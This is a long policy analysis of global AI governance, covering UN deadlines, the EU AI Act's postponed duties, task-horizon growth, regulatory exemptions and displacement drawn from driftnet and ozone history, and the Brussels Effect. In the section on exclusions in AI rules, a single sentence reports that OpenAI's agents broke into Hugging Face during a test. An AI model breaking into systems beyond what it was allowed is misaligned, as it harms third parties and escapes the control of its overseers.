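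The UN chief's closing appeal the same day was weaker. He asked governments to "begin discussions" on the framework, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. A government could satisfy that request with a single meeting. When he repeated his proposal to the Security Council the next day, he spoke of "working toward" a framework, and Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported no date for it.

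The Secretary-General can't make governments negotiate, and Guterres will leave office at the end of December 2026, eleven months before his deadline. Governments had not yet chosen his successor when he spoke. He said he would tell the next Secretary-General about the need to control AI, but that person could drop the deadline.

The framework Guterres has in mind would be easier to finish than a treaty that sets limits. In *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said before the summit that the framework would not mean uniform global regulation. He said countries could make different choices but share terminology, comparable tests and information about serious incidents and near misses. Gill listed three opportunities to act on these ideas in 2027: a second Global Dialogue in New York in May, a Swiss summit in June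 and a G20 summit in Manchester in December. The Manchester summit would come too late for the 23 November deadline, one year after Guterres's speech.

Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. In September 2026 they and the other G20 members had accepted a very different set of principles, an American proposal for light regulation of new technologies that discourages governments from creating new bodies to regulate AI. Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* reported that leaders were to adopt these non-binding principles formally in December. They seem likely to meet that date, because they have already agreed on the text and it requires little of them. The independent oversight Guterres wants might not need a new regulator, but a government that dislikes the idea could cite the principles against it.

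A deadline would matter more if missing it had consequences. In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call, and argued that companies should have to accept its principles to get access to markets. If enough large markets imposed this condition from a set date, developers would have a commercial reason to accept the principles by then.

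### The EU moves its own date

The EU's member governments and Parliament can set legally binding deadlines for companies. The AI Act became law in August 2024, with its duties phased in over the next three years. In 2026 lawmakers changed two of the deadlines.

| Part of the AI Act | Original date | After the 2026 change |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Same, with new bans from 2 December 2026 |
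| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Same |
| Commission's power to fine developers of those models | 2 August 2026 | Same |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The main reason for the delay was that the European standards bodies had not finished writing the technical standards that companies were supposed to use to show that their high-risk systems complied. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the duties should begin only after it had confirmed that standards or other support were ready, with final dates in December 2027 and August 2028 in case it never did. Under this proposal, uncertainty would have delayed the rules, whereas in the driftnet case it led to the ban. Lawmakers instead made the final dates the fixed start dates.

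If EU governments and members of the European Parliament had failed to agree in time, the original duties would have applied on 2 August 2026, whether or not standards were ready. That gave those who wanted a delay a reason to compromise. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that the postponement took effect on 27 July, six days before the original date.

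A legal deadline is much firmer than a target, but lawmakers can still move it. They postponed the Act's high-risk rules, so companies that had prepared early paid for work that their competitors could put off, and some may wait longer next time. The Act's duties on frontier models kept their original dates.

### Three speeds of doubling

In September 2024, UN members agreed in the Global Digital Compact to hold a global dialogue on AI. Guterres, in *Secretary-General's remarks at High-level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch the Global Dialogue*, called the compact the first universal agreement on AI governance. He launched the dialogue a year later, and it first met in July 2026, 21 months after members agreed to hold it. A month before that meeting, the UN's scientific panel warned that AI was "outpacing" governments' ability to adapt, according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer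 robots’*.

Political attention to AI has grown much faster than the institutions for governing it. Gill said that 135 countries mentioned AI in their General Assembly speeches in September 2026, compared with about 50 the year before and three in 2017.

One measure of AI's pace is growth in the *task horizon*, which METR, an American research group, uses to compare models. The horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model completes in half of its attempts. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, while METR's longer series since 2019 showed it doubling around every seven months. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic both later estimated a doubling time of about four months.

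If the horizon kept doubling every four months, it would double six times during the two-year Geneva mandate and grow by a factor of 64. The table shows how much this growth depends on the doubling time.

| Period | Length | Growth if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guterres's deadline for a framework | 12 months | 3 times | 8 times | 17 times |
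| EU delay for hiring, credit and similar uses | 16 months | 5 times | 16 times | 44 times |
| Geneva mandate on autonomous weapons | 24 months | 11 times | 64 times | About 295 times |

These are extrapolations, and METR can no longer check the trend reliably. In May 2026 it said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least that level. Multiplying 16 hours by 64 gives 1,024 hours, or about six months of full-time work, far beyond anything METR has tested. A correction to its method in March had cut its figures for recent models by up to 20%.

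The measure is also narrow. A model with a 16-hour horizon still fails half of the 16-hour tasks, and most of the tasks involve software and have clear right answers, while real jobs are often messier. The horizon does not directly measure how well a drone can tell a soldier from a civilian, so it is a poor guide to what will change in the Geneva talks. It is more relevant to Guterres's framework, which would cover general-purpose models.

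If negotiators drew up a list of dangerous abilities at the start of a two-year process, it could be badly out of date by the end, even at the slowest rate in the table. Reviews every four years, the minimum under the ozone treaty, would also be too slow. The horizon would grow about 4,000-fold between reviews if it doubled every four months, and more than 100-fold if it doubled every seven. Negotiators could partly address this by letting a technical body update the tests every few months without reopening the treaty.

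A conditional ban would make slow talks less of a problem, because delay would no longer leave developers free to continue. Governments could agree, for example, that training above a certain amount of computation must stop on a set date unless a joint panel finds that developers can control the resulting models. The United States and China would have to accept that date knowing that the panel might never reach that finding. After Kratsios's statement in New Delhi, the current American government seems unlikely to do so.

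## Regional exemptions and the movement of activity elsewhere

Negotiators often exempt only some of the countries or activities that a rule would otherwise cover. These exemptions can win over governments that would have refused the full rule, but they also let the restricted activity move to where it is exempt. The EU's postponement of its duties on high-risk AI, by contrast, gave every company the same extra time.

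*Extra time for some states* suits a government that accepts the goal but can't yet afford to meet it. The activity can grow in those states during the delay, and companies that invest there have a reason to lobby for an extension.

*Regional exemptions* are clauses that free a place or a group of states from a rule, for a time or permanently. Some give states extra time to comply. Others are *carve-outs for a place*, which suit governments whose fishing crews or factories depend on that place. A carve-out can do more lasting damage to the rule than extra time, because it often has no end date and outsiders can move in.

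Negotiators can also leave out a purpose or a type of actor, such as armies, small companies or the coastal driftnet crews whose governments might have opposed the 1989 resolution. A company can benefit from this kind of exclusion without moving, by describing its work differently or staying just below a size limit.

### Where the driftnet boats went

The 1989 resolution set an earlier deadline for the South Pacific than for other waters. The Bangor Daily News reported in 1991 that this had pushed many vessels into the North Pacific, the Atlantic and the Caribbean, even though the resolution froze expansion there. This is *displacement*, the movement of a restricted activity to a place where the rule does not apply. Crews who left the South Pacific had to find other fish, but they could take their boats and nets with them.

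Earlier restrictions may have helped bring driftnet boats to the South Pacific. Caddell, in *The prohibition of driftnet fishing in European Community waters*, cites research that attributes the fleet's growth there to shrinking opportunities in the North Pacific. The northern season had been cut to six months, and the United States had shut Japanese boats out of its waters after they broke American rules.

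The *displacement rate* measures how much of a restriction's effect is lost in this way. It is the increase in the activity outside the restricted area divided by the reduction inside:

displacement rate = increase outside ÷ reduction inside

Suppose a ban cuts fishing in one ocean by 100 units, and fishing elsewhere rises by 60 units as a result. The leakage rate is 60 ÷ 100, or 0.6, and the ban reduces total fishing by only 40 units. At a rate of 1, the ban would move fishing without reducing it, and at a rate above 1, total fishing would rise.

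Only the increase caused by the ban counts. If fishing elsewhere would have grown by 20 units anyway, the ban caused only 40 of the 60. The rate is then 0.4, and the ban reduces total fishing by 60 units.

French driftnet fishing in the Atlantic was already expanding before the Tarawa Declaration, so displacement by the Pacific ban can't explain all of the Atlantic's new driftnets. French officials tried driftnets for albacore on two boats in 1986, and 20 French boats were using them a year later. By 1994, there were 64 French boats, 18 Irish and 12 British.

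Calculating a displacement rate for the South Pacific would require knowing how many boats moved, how much they fished afterwards, and what they would have done without the resolution. Accounts from the time describe the movement but don't give these figures. Even a reliable rate would not be enough to determine the harm to wildlife. If each relocated net killed twice as many dolphins as before, total dolphin deaths would rise even at a displacement rate of 0.6.

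### Sixteen years of exceptions in Europe

The UN moratorium applied only to large driftnets on the high seas, and most governments took "large" to mean longer than 2.5 kilometres. European governments eventually went much further, but they did not close the gaps in their own rules until 2008.

| Adopted | New restriction | What remained legal |
|---|---|---|
| January 1992 | No nets over 2.5 km on the high seas or in most European Community waters | Longer nets in the Baltic; nets up to 5 km for some Atlantic albacore boats until the end of 1993; shorter nets |
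| June 1998 | No driftnets of any length for tuna, swordfish, sharks and other listed fish from 2002 | Driftnets in the Baltic; a reduced fleet elsewhere until the end of 2001 |
| April 2004 | No driftnets in the Baltic from 2008 | A shrinking Baltic fleet until then |

France had asked for the albacore exception, which was open only to boats that had fished this way in the previous two seasons. The exception eased the change for French crews, but France still opposed the 1992 regulation, along with Italy and Ireland, and the three lost the vote.

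The Baltic exception lasted much longer. The surrounding countries' waters cover the whole sea, so it has no high seas and the UN moratorium never applied there. A separate fisheries commission allowed driftnets up to 21 kilometres long. Only four of the countries around the Baltic belonged to the EU before 2004, so an EU ban would have left crews from Poland and the Baltic states free to keep using driftnets alongside boats that had to stop. When those countries joined, the EU could cover the whole sea except Russia's waters with one rule, and it adopted the ban within days.

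European crews did not always obey the rules. One study estimated that illegal Spanish driftnets near the Strait of Gibraltar killed 366 dolphins in 1993 and 289 in 1994. Some owners reregistered their boats in other countries. The EU paid to scrap or convert driftnet boats, but Caddell found substantial evidence that several countries took millions of euros and let driftnetting continue.

Italy was the hardest case. Its swordfish crews said nets shorter than about eight kilometres were unprofitable, and they responded to the first national restrictions in 1991 with blockades. The government asked the EU to allow nine-kilometre nets, but the EU refused. There is some evidence that the government then told the crews to ignore the law.

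The French and Italian governments also took advantage of the lack of a clear definition. France allowed a net called the *thonaille* and Italy one called the *ferrettara*, though both were close to ordinary driftnets. Environmental groups took the French government to the country's highest administrative court, which struck down the permission for the *thonaille* in 2005. The EU agreed on a definition of driftnets in 2007, fifteen years after it first restricted them.

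Pressure from outside the EU's enforcement system often worked better. After American campaigners won a court case that would have triggered trade sanctions, Italy promised in 1996 to end its driftnetting through a conversion scheme expected to cost $235 million. Many Italian boats kept using driftnets, however, and in 2001 the campaigners failed to get the sanctions process restarted. In Ireland, the European Commission threatened legal action under a wildlife law, and the government banned salmon driftnets from 2007 and set up a €25 million fund for the crews. Ireland's combination of a credible penalty and compensation seems to have worked better than either money or slow legal proceedings did in Italy.

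### Moroccan nets and Spanish buyers

Much of the argument over driftnets has since moved to Morocco. The environmental news site Mongabay reported in 2026 that the Environmental Justice Foundation, a British campaign group, had documented 843 Moroccan vessels carrying driftnets in five ports in August and September 2024. The group also filmed eight boats setting banned nets at sea. The port count is good evidence that the nets are common, but weaker evidence of how many boats break the law, because some short driftnets are legal in the Mediterranean.

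The international tuna commission, ICCAT, banned driftnets for large fish such as swordfish and tuna there in 2003. Another regional body permits nets under 2.5 kilometres for smaller fish. The European Union's *Discussion paper on driftnets* (2024) explains why inspectors struggled to enforce this combination:

- ICCAT had not defined a driftnet or a fishery for large fish.
- It banned using driftnets but not carrying them, and a net drifting by itself is hard to link to a boat.
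- A crew could carry several short nets and join them in the water.

Legal short nets therefore made it harder to enforce the ban on long ones. An exclusion meant for small-scale fishing can weaken a rule even when few people legitimately use it, because inspectors have to prove that it doesn't apply.

European boats can no longer legally use driftnets to catch swordfish, but fish caught this way may still be sold in Europe. El Periódico's *Denuncian que España importa pescado capturado ilegalmente* (2026) reports campaigners' findings that Spain imports an amount of swordfish equal to 78.8% of Morocco's declared landings. Some of it may then be sold to other EU countries. Banning a fishing method without effective checks on imports can move the fishing abroad while demand at home remains. These figures can't show how much of Morocco's driftnetting exists because European crews stopped, since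 Moroccan crews might have fished for the same market anyway.

Spanish crews complain about other unequal rules too. EU law limits their Mediterranean trawlers to about 130 days a year, while Moroccan and Algerian boats have no such limit, according to El Español's *España pierde la guerra de la pesca contra Marruecos* (2026). The newspaper attributes the Spanish fleet's decline, from 22,000 vessels in 1986 to about 8,430, partly to this competition but also to fuel prices. The decline is not by itself evidence that fishing has moved to Morocco.

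Complaints like these can help a rule spread. An industry restricted by its own government has a commercial reason to want the same restriction on its competitors. In the early 1990s, Basque crews who caught albacore with poles and lines allied with environmental groups to campaign against French driftnets. In 2026 Spanish fishing interests again wanted a wider ban. An industry can also ask its government to relax the rule, and Valencia's fisheries minister was pressing Brussels for terms that would spare the local fleet.

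Morocco had become one of the strongest supporters of tighter rules. In 2025 it joined the EU and South Korea in proposing the *Draft Recommendation by ICCAT establishing a ban on driftnets*, which would have prohibited both using and carrying the nets across the whole area that ICCAT manages, the Atlantic and its neighbouring seas. The proposal kept an exclusion for traditional fishing but made it easy to check. A boat had to be under 10 metres long, stay within 3 nautical miles of the shore, and use only small-mesh nets that were meant for small tuna and stayed attached to the boat.

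ICCAT decides by consensus, and the proposal failed. An investigator from the Environmental Justice Foundation told Mongabay that the United States had objected, even though American pressure had done much to end large-scale driftnetting in the early 1990s.

In November 2026 the commission agreed on a driftnet ban in international waters of the Atlantic, according to Europa Press' *España mejora opciones de Pesca en el Atlántico con alzas de capturas*. Europa Press added four days later that boats from member countries may not carry driftnets there for large species such as tuna and swordfish. The 2025 draft would also have covered coastal countries' own waters. The new ban seems to exempt them, which probably made consensus easier. The ban alone does not stop driftnetting in the Alboran Sea, between Morocco and Spain, where the campaigners filmed.

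The EU has tried to tighten the rules in other oceans. In April 2026, it proposed extending the Indian Ocean's high-seas ban on large driftnets to all driftnets (*On the Prohibition to Use Large-Scale Driftnets in the IOTC Area*).

### The grace period that ended

The Montreal Protocol's ten-year grace period was open only to developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person a year. Without the extra time, countries such as China and India would have had little reason to join. They had contributed little to the damage to the ozone layer, and their people were only beginning to buy refrigerators.

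The limit per person allowed high total use in populous countries, even though it looked strict. China had about 1.1 billion people, so it could have used some 330,000 tonnes of CFCs a year, close to a third of what the whole world used in 1986. Production in China and India grew during the 1990s. Smugglers also brought cheap CFCs into the United States and Europe after industrial countries had stopped making them for most uses. So the grace period caused some activity to move elsewhere, although the limits on trade with countries outside the treaty gave companies less reason to move factories to those countries.

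Developing countries nevertheless phased out CFCs on schedule. They had to freeze their CFC use in 1999, halve it by 2005, cut it by 85% by 2007 and end nearly all of it by 2010. Industrial countries had brought their own final deadline forward to 1996, so developing countries had fourteen more years to finish. China closed most of its remaining production in July 2007, two and a half years early.

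Governments had fixed the dates in advance, so developing countries would have needed other countries' agreement to extend them. The intermediate cuts showed whether each country was on course. The treaty's fund paid for the change, including $150 million to close China's CFC factories. Substitutes also became cheaper during the wait, which made the final cut easier than it would have been in 1987.

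Some CFC production continued or resumed illegally. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one important CFC had been rising for several years, and later research traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the findings became public. Atmospheric measurements had revealed production that no government had reported. Unreported use of nets at sea or of computation in a data centre is much harder to detect.

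A rule on shark fins that ICCAT agreed in November 2026 shows how a grace period can be written to last. Some crews cut off sharks' fins and throw the bodies overboard. Inspectors can detect this most easily if every shark arrives in port with its fins attached. According to dpa-AFX's *Haischutzkonferenz*, governments agreed after 18 years of talks that fins must stay attached to fresh sharks from 2027. In a compromise led by Japan, they gave freezer fleets until 2030 and let them use other methods, such as cutting off the fins and tagging them to match the bodies.

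Down To Earth's *Atlantic tuna commission agrees on shark finning rules* (2026) reported that these alternatives may stay legal after 2029 if at least three countries officially and consistently use them. A country that wants to keep the exemption therefore has a reason to use it and to find two others that will do the same. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, using the grace period did not entitle a country to a longer one.

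### Exclusions in AI rules

Some AI rules already exempt systems based on their purpose. The EU's AI Act, for example, does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. EU governments regard national security as their own responsibility, and many would have opposed a law that let the EU inspect their armies' software.

The word "only" narrows the exclusion, so if a company also sells a military model to banks, the Act covers the sale to banks. But a general-purpose model can write code for both a bank and an intelligence agency, which makes its purpose harder to observe than the length of a net. A government could shield a risky training run by calling it a defence project, much as France and Italy protected driftnets by renaming them. In an international agreement, each government would want to judge its own national security claims, and the others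 could check those claims only by looking at the secrets the exclusion protects.

The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. This reassures universities and lets companies experiment without filing paperwork each time. Ordinary software poses little risk before release, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. An exclusion for testing would be hard to defend in a treaty meant to prevent such accidents.

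Size thresholds, such as California's for computation and revenue, win the support of start-ups and their investors. Revenue is easy to check but a poor guide to danger, since a start-up can raise billions from investors while earning almost nothing. Computation is a better guide but still imperfect. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for example, took only about a twenty-fifth of the computation in California's threshold. Developers can also avoid a rule without moving their work elsewhere by keeping their models just below the threshold, which shifts activity from large models to slightly smaller ones.

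### Moving a training run

A developer can avoid a rule by moving its training abroad only if the rule depends on where the computers are. The duties in California's law and the EU's rules for general-purpose models depend on the developer or its product, so a company would not escape them by sending the same training run to a data centre in Texas or Abu Dhabi. It could escape a national ban on training above a certain size this way if the ban applied only to computers inside the country.

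A company with access to chips elsewhere could move its AI training more easily, in some ways, than a fishing company could move its fleet. Engineers can run a distant data centre from their desks, and customers don't notice where a model was trained. But the company would need enough suitable chips and electricity in one place. New sites take years to build, so a sudden ban would mostly push training into existing data centres, while a ban announced years ahead would give companies time to build others.

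American export controls have already moved some AI training to other countries. The controls limit sales of advanced chips to China, and Chinese companies have responded partly by renting computers in Southeast Asia. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train models on servers with Nvidia chips there. In November 2026, Washington issued a rule on foreign data centres to try to close this route. Export controls are meant to hold back a rival rather than make AI safer, but the response to them shows that companies can move training abroad when a rule makes it worthwhile.

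Data centres have moved because of ordinary planning rules too. Singapore stopped approving new ones in 2019 to save electricity and land, and resumed on a small scale in 2022. Developers built many across the border in Johor, Malaysia, where land and power were cheaper. Some would have gone there anyway, so Singapore's pause doesn't account for all of Johor's boom.

The effect of AI safety laws is harder to isolate. Companies choose sites based on electricity, chips, taxes and speed of construction, and a company that dislikes a law may blame the law for a move the company had already planned. A fair test would compare similar developers just above and just below a legal threshold, before and after the law took effect, but the evidence would still be weak because there are so few frontier developers.

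The displacement rate may also be a poor measure of how well a ban reduces the most serious AI risks. If a ban removes 40 of every 100 tonnes of a pollutant, the damage falls by about 40%. But if the danger is that somebody builds a model nobody can control, one training run in an exempt country could be enough. Even a ban with a displacement rate of 0.1 would then only delay that model, and the length of the delay would matter more than the share of training the ban stopped.

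## How one jurisdiction's rule reaches other countries through a firm's products

Some companies that face a strict rule stay and apply it even in countries that never adopted it, because making one version of a product is cheaper than making two. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people in Europe the right to have a company erase their personal data or hand over a copy. In 2019, 58% of popular websites offered both rights to Americans too, according to a student thesis that Siegmann and Anderljung cite in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

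The *Brussels Effect* is the spread of EU rules abroad when firms apply them worldwide or other governments copy them. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term and argued in *The Brussels Effect* (2012) that the EU can export its standards without international institutions or other countries' cooperation. If that also works for frontier AI, some limits could spread without a treaty.

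### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford's *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021) gives five conditions a jurisdiction must meet to regulate the world in this way. The last column applies them to frontier AI in the EU.

| Condition | Why it matters | Frontier AI in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| A large consumer market | Companies lose too much by leaving | At least 15% of the world AI market, by Siegmann and Anderljung's 2022 estimate |
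| The capacity to regulate | Officials have to write workable rules and enforce them | The Commission has been able to fine model developers since August 2026 |
| The political will to be strict | A company that meets the strictest rule usually meets the others | The AI Act has no federal equivalent in the United States |
| Targets that can't easily move | Consumers stay where they are, while capital can leave | Customers stay, but developers do most of their training elsewhere |
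| A product that is costly to divide | Otherwise companies sell a strict version in one place and a looser one elsewhere | Depends on the duty |

To explain why companies sometimes follow one rule everywhere, Bradford relies most on the difficulty of dividing a product between markets. The obstacle can be legal. Two companies can't merge in America and stay separate in Europe, so a European veto stops the whole merger. It can also be technical, when engineers have built privacy settings deep into a service, or economic, when a second production line costs too much. Some companies could divide their products but prefer a single reputation for high standards.

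Bradford calls it a *de facto* effect when companies choose to apply EU rules abroad, and a *de jure* effect when other governments write similar rules into law, as South Korea partly did with its AI Basic Act. A *de facto* effect can lead to a *de jure* one, because a company that already complies may lobby its own government to put the same burden on its rivals. But Siegmann and Anderljung knew of only one EU regulation, a scheme for environmental management, where researchers had shown this happening. Worldwide compliance by companies is therefore weak evidence that their governments will adopt similar rules. Such compliance is also less secure than a law, since a company can stop when its costs change.

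### Leave, divide or comply everywhere

When one market adopts a strict rule, a company that sells worldwide can leave that market, keep a separate version for it, or apply the rule everywhere. Siegmann and Anderljung compare the profit from each choice. In simplified form, a company that stays applies the rule worldwide if

D > W

- *D* is the cost of keeping a separate version, including duplicated development, telling customers apart and preparing separate paperwork for other countries.
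- *W* is the extra cost of complying outside the strict market, including sales lost because customers there prefer the looser version. It can be negative if customers see compliance as a sign of quality.

The company stays only if

E > F + the smaller of D and W

- *E* is its profit in the strict market before any of these costs.
- *F* is the cost of complying there.

The table shows three invented cases, in millions of dollars a year. Profits are relative to what the firm would earn by leaving Europe and selling the looser product everywhere else.

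| | Duty to clean the training data | Ban on one feature | Costly tests for a niche product |
|---|---|---|---|
| European profit before the rule (E) | 500 | 500 | 100 |
| Cost of complying in Europe (F) | 50 | 10 | 90 |
| Cost of a separate version (D) | 200 | 5 | 20 |
| Extra cost of complying worldwide (W) | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| Profit from a separate version (E − F − D) | 250 | 485 | −10 |
| Profit from complying worldwide (E − F − W) | 420 | 430 | −20 |
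| Best choice | Comply worldwide | Keep a separate version | Leave Europe |

In the first case, the company would have to train a second model to keep using the old data for other markets, so it uses the clean data for everyone. In the second, it can switch the feature off for Europeans and keep earning money from it elsewhere. In the third, the European market is too small to pay for the tests.

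A company can also launch late. Suppose the maker of the niche product waits three months, which cuts its first-year European profit by a quarter, from 100 to 75. If the extra time lets it use cheaper tests that cut the cost of complying from 90 to 40, a separate version earns 75 − 40 − 20 = 15. Launching late is then better than leaving, and both are better than launching on time.

The calculation is harder in real cases, because a company may not know in advance how customers will react or how strictly officials will interpret a rule. But the comparison still explains some companies' choices. Tesla used a software update to limit its driver-assistance system in Europe and left its cars elsewhere unchanged, because a separate version cost it little. Staff costs also discourage worldwide compliance, since a duty that requires human reviewers becomes more expensive with every country where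 a company applies it. Facebook had between 15,000 and 35,000 content moderators, by one 2021 estimate.

### Training once, releasing many times

A developer usually trains a frontier model once and sells it in many countries. If a rule changes what goes into that training, the developer needs a second training run to offer a version elsewhere that doesn't follow the rule. Siegmann and Anderljung call this "early forking" because the two versions have to separate near the start of development. In 2022 they put the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-3 at about $4.6 million, and frontier models have since become far more expensive to train.

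A developer can usually comply with European rules on release after the model is built, without changing the version it offers elsewhere. It can add a label for European users, switch off a tool, or block European internet addresses. If a rule forbids release before a certain test, the developer can delay the European release until it has run the test.

The line between training and release is less sharp than this suggests, because developers can change a model's behaviour after the main training run. If they can meet a duty by fine-tuning the model or filtering its answers, a European version may be cheap to make. Siegmann and Anderljung thought it was an open empirical question how far this would work.

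Some duties are hard to confine to Europe. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to protect them from theft, and guarding a copy in Ireland does little good if thieves can take the same model from a server in Texas. Test findings about a model also hold outside Europe. If an evaluation for European officials finds that a model can help someone make a weapon, the danger is the same in Canada, and an American court might later ask why the company fixed the problem only for Europeans.

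The argument that training rules spread to other countries is weakest for limits on capability. Developers sell several models at once, so a company facing a European cap on training could offer Europeans last year's model and train a larger one for everyone else, without a separate training run for Europe.

Complying with such a cap worldwide could also cost a developer more than it earns in Europe. Suppose it earns 15% of its revenue in Europe and 85% elsewhere, with the same profit margin in both. If offering a weaker model cost it 18% of its sales outside Europe, it would lose 15.3% of its total revenue, slightly more than its European share. That many sales could easily be lost if customers who pay for capability switched to a rival. The EU can therefore probably spread duties to test, document and secure a model this way, but a low cap on what developers may train would be much harder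 to spread.

The AI Act's training duties are also weakened by the fact that they apply when a developer places a model on the European market. A company that wants to sell there has to consider European law while it trains a model, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the Act's computing threshold. A developer cannot easily follow a training duty for one region alone, but it can avoid the duty by keeping the model off the European market.

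### What the 2022 forecasts got right

When the AI Act was still a draft, Siegmann and Anderljung expected firms to comply worldwide with some parts of it but not others. They called their conclusions tentative.

| Expectation in 2022 | Record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Large companies would mostly stay in the European market | Held for most American developers, with some products late or missing |
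| Rules for general-purpose models could spread through products, if the final law covered such models and compliance required early changes | The law covers them; the worldwide effect is hard to separate from other causes |
| Companies would probably apply new rules on AI in medical devices worldwide, and perhaps those on managing workers | Not yet testable, since lawmakers postponed the duties to 2027 and 2028 |
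| The United States was unlikely to regulate more strictly than the EU | Held for federal legislation, though Washington has restricted foreigners' access to some frontier models |
| EU rules were less likely to spread through Chinese companies, because most of the dominant ones did not operate abroad | The premise is out of date for AI models, which Chinese developers now offer worldwide |

The forecast about staying in the market is the clearest success. The forecast about general-purpose models was more of a conditional statement, and only its first condition has clearly been met. The strongest forecast about products, which concerns medical devices, cannot be tested until at least August 2028.

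Siegmann and Anderljung also expected companies to reuse documents prepared for European officials. This is probably the easiest worldwide effect to get, because a risk assessment or a summary of training data takes almost no effort to copy. If a company has to publish the document, people outside Europe can read it the day it appears, and they may learn something about a model even though their own governments have no rule on it.

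### Who signed the EU's code of practice

The AI Act states its duties for general-purpose models in broad terms. To show companies how to meet them, independent experts wrote a code of practice in a process with nearly 1,000 participants, as Hill reported in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The code, published on 10 July 2025, has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The third is only for developers of the most advanced models.

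Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they must obey the Act either way. The Commission promised to focus on whether signatories follow the code, according to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). Observers expected signatories to face lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025). A company that refuses to sign must prove its compliance another way.

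| Response to the code | Developers |
|---|---|
| Signed all three chapters | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI and 15 others |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Did not sign | Meta, and well-known Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba |

These positions come from the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* as of September 2026. The list is shorter than it was in August 2025, when Kroet (2025) counted 26 initial signatories, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the other large developers are still on it.

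Meta said the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. xAI accepted the safety chapter but called the copyright provisions overreach. Its choice is consistent with the burden each imposes. A developer can write a safety plan without changing its model, while a copyright duty affects which books, articles and pictures go into training. The Act says that developers selling in Europe should respect its copyright rules wherever they train, which is the EU's most direct attempt to extend a training rule abroad.

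Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not show that a company changed anything outside Europe. Signatories to its safety chapter commit to writing a framework for managing severe risks, but Anthropic and OpenAI had published such frameworks in 2023 and Google in 2024. California has also required large developers to publish one since January 2026. The code may have made the frameworks more detailed or harder to abandon, and xAI's acceptance of the safety chapter suggests that the code can influence a company that dislikes its other chapters. Better evidence of an effect outside Europe would be a developer that delayed an American launch to finish a test that only the EU required. Without such a case, it is safer to say that the EU mostly wrote down what the leading developers were already doing.

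In that case, the companies influenced the EU at least as much as the EU influenced them. The duties would be shallow, in Downs and colleagues' sense, for those companies and deeper for a developer that previously had no framework.

### Products that reached Europe late or not at all

Several companies have released AI products later in Europe than elsewhere. OpenAI launched its video generator Sora in the United States in December 2024 and in the EU at the end of February 2025. Apple brought its AI features to European iPhones in the spring of 2025, about five months after their American launch. It had earlier blamed an EU competition law for the delay. In April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 models under a licence that gave no rights to companies based in the EU, although Europeans could still use products that others had built with the models.

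Meta did this with only a few lines in a licence. It didn't have to train a European model or give up the looser one, so its *D* was close to zero. The clause mainly kept European companies from building on the models and did nothing to make the models safer.

The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models did not begin until 2 August 2025, so they can't have directly required any of these decisions. Companies may have acted partly in anticipation of them, but privacy and competition law are at least as likely to explain the delays. Meta had already spent months arguing with European privacy regulators over training on users' posts. American policy has since become another possible reason. Europeans lost access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, when the company suspended them to comply with US export controls.

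A late launch can still mean a rule worked if the company used the time to test or fix the product. Otherwise, European customers wait while customers elsewhere use the same model, and European safety officials learn about its failures only after they happen.

### How the Commission has used its powers

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal questions later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the questions to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, since 29 August was a Saturday and Mätzler's firm represents model developers in dealings with the office.

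According to Mondaq, there were two sets of questions:

- One asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation, and monitoring after release.
- The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the office.

Chinese companies were among those that received questions, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Receiving questions does not mean a company broke the law. Some of the missing summaries may have been legal, because developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. Even so, a year after the duty began, more than 30 companies had not published a summary that could have informed people everywhere. A rule has little chance of spreading abroad through companies'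 products if those companies don't follow it in Europe.

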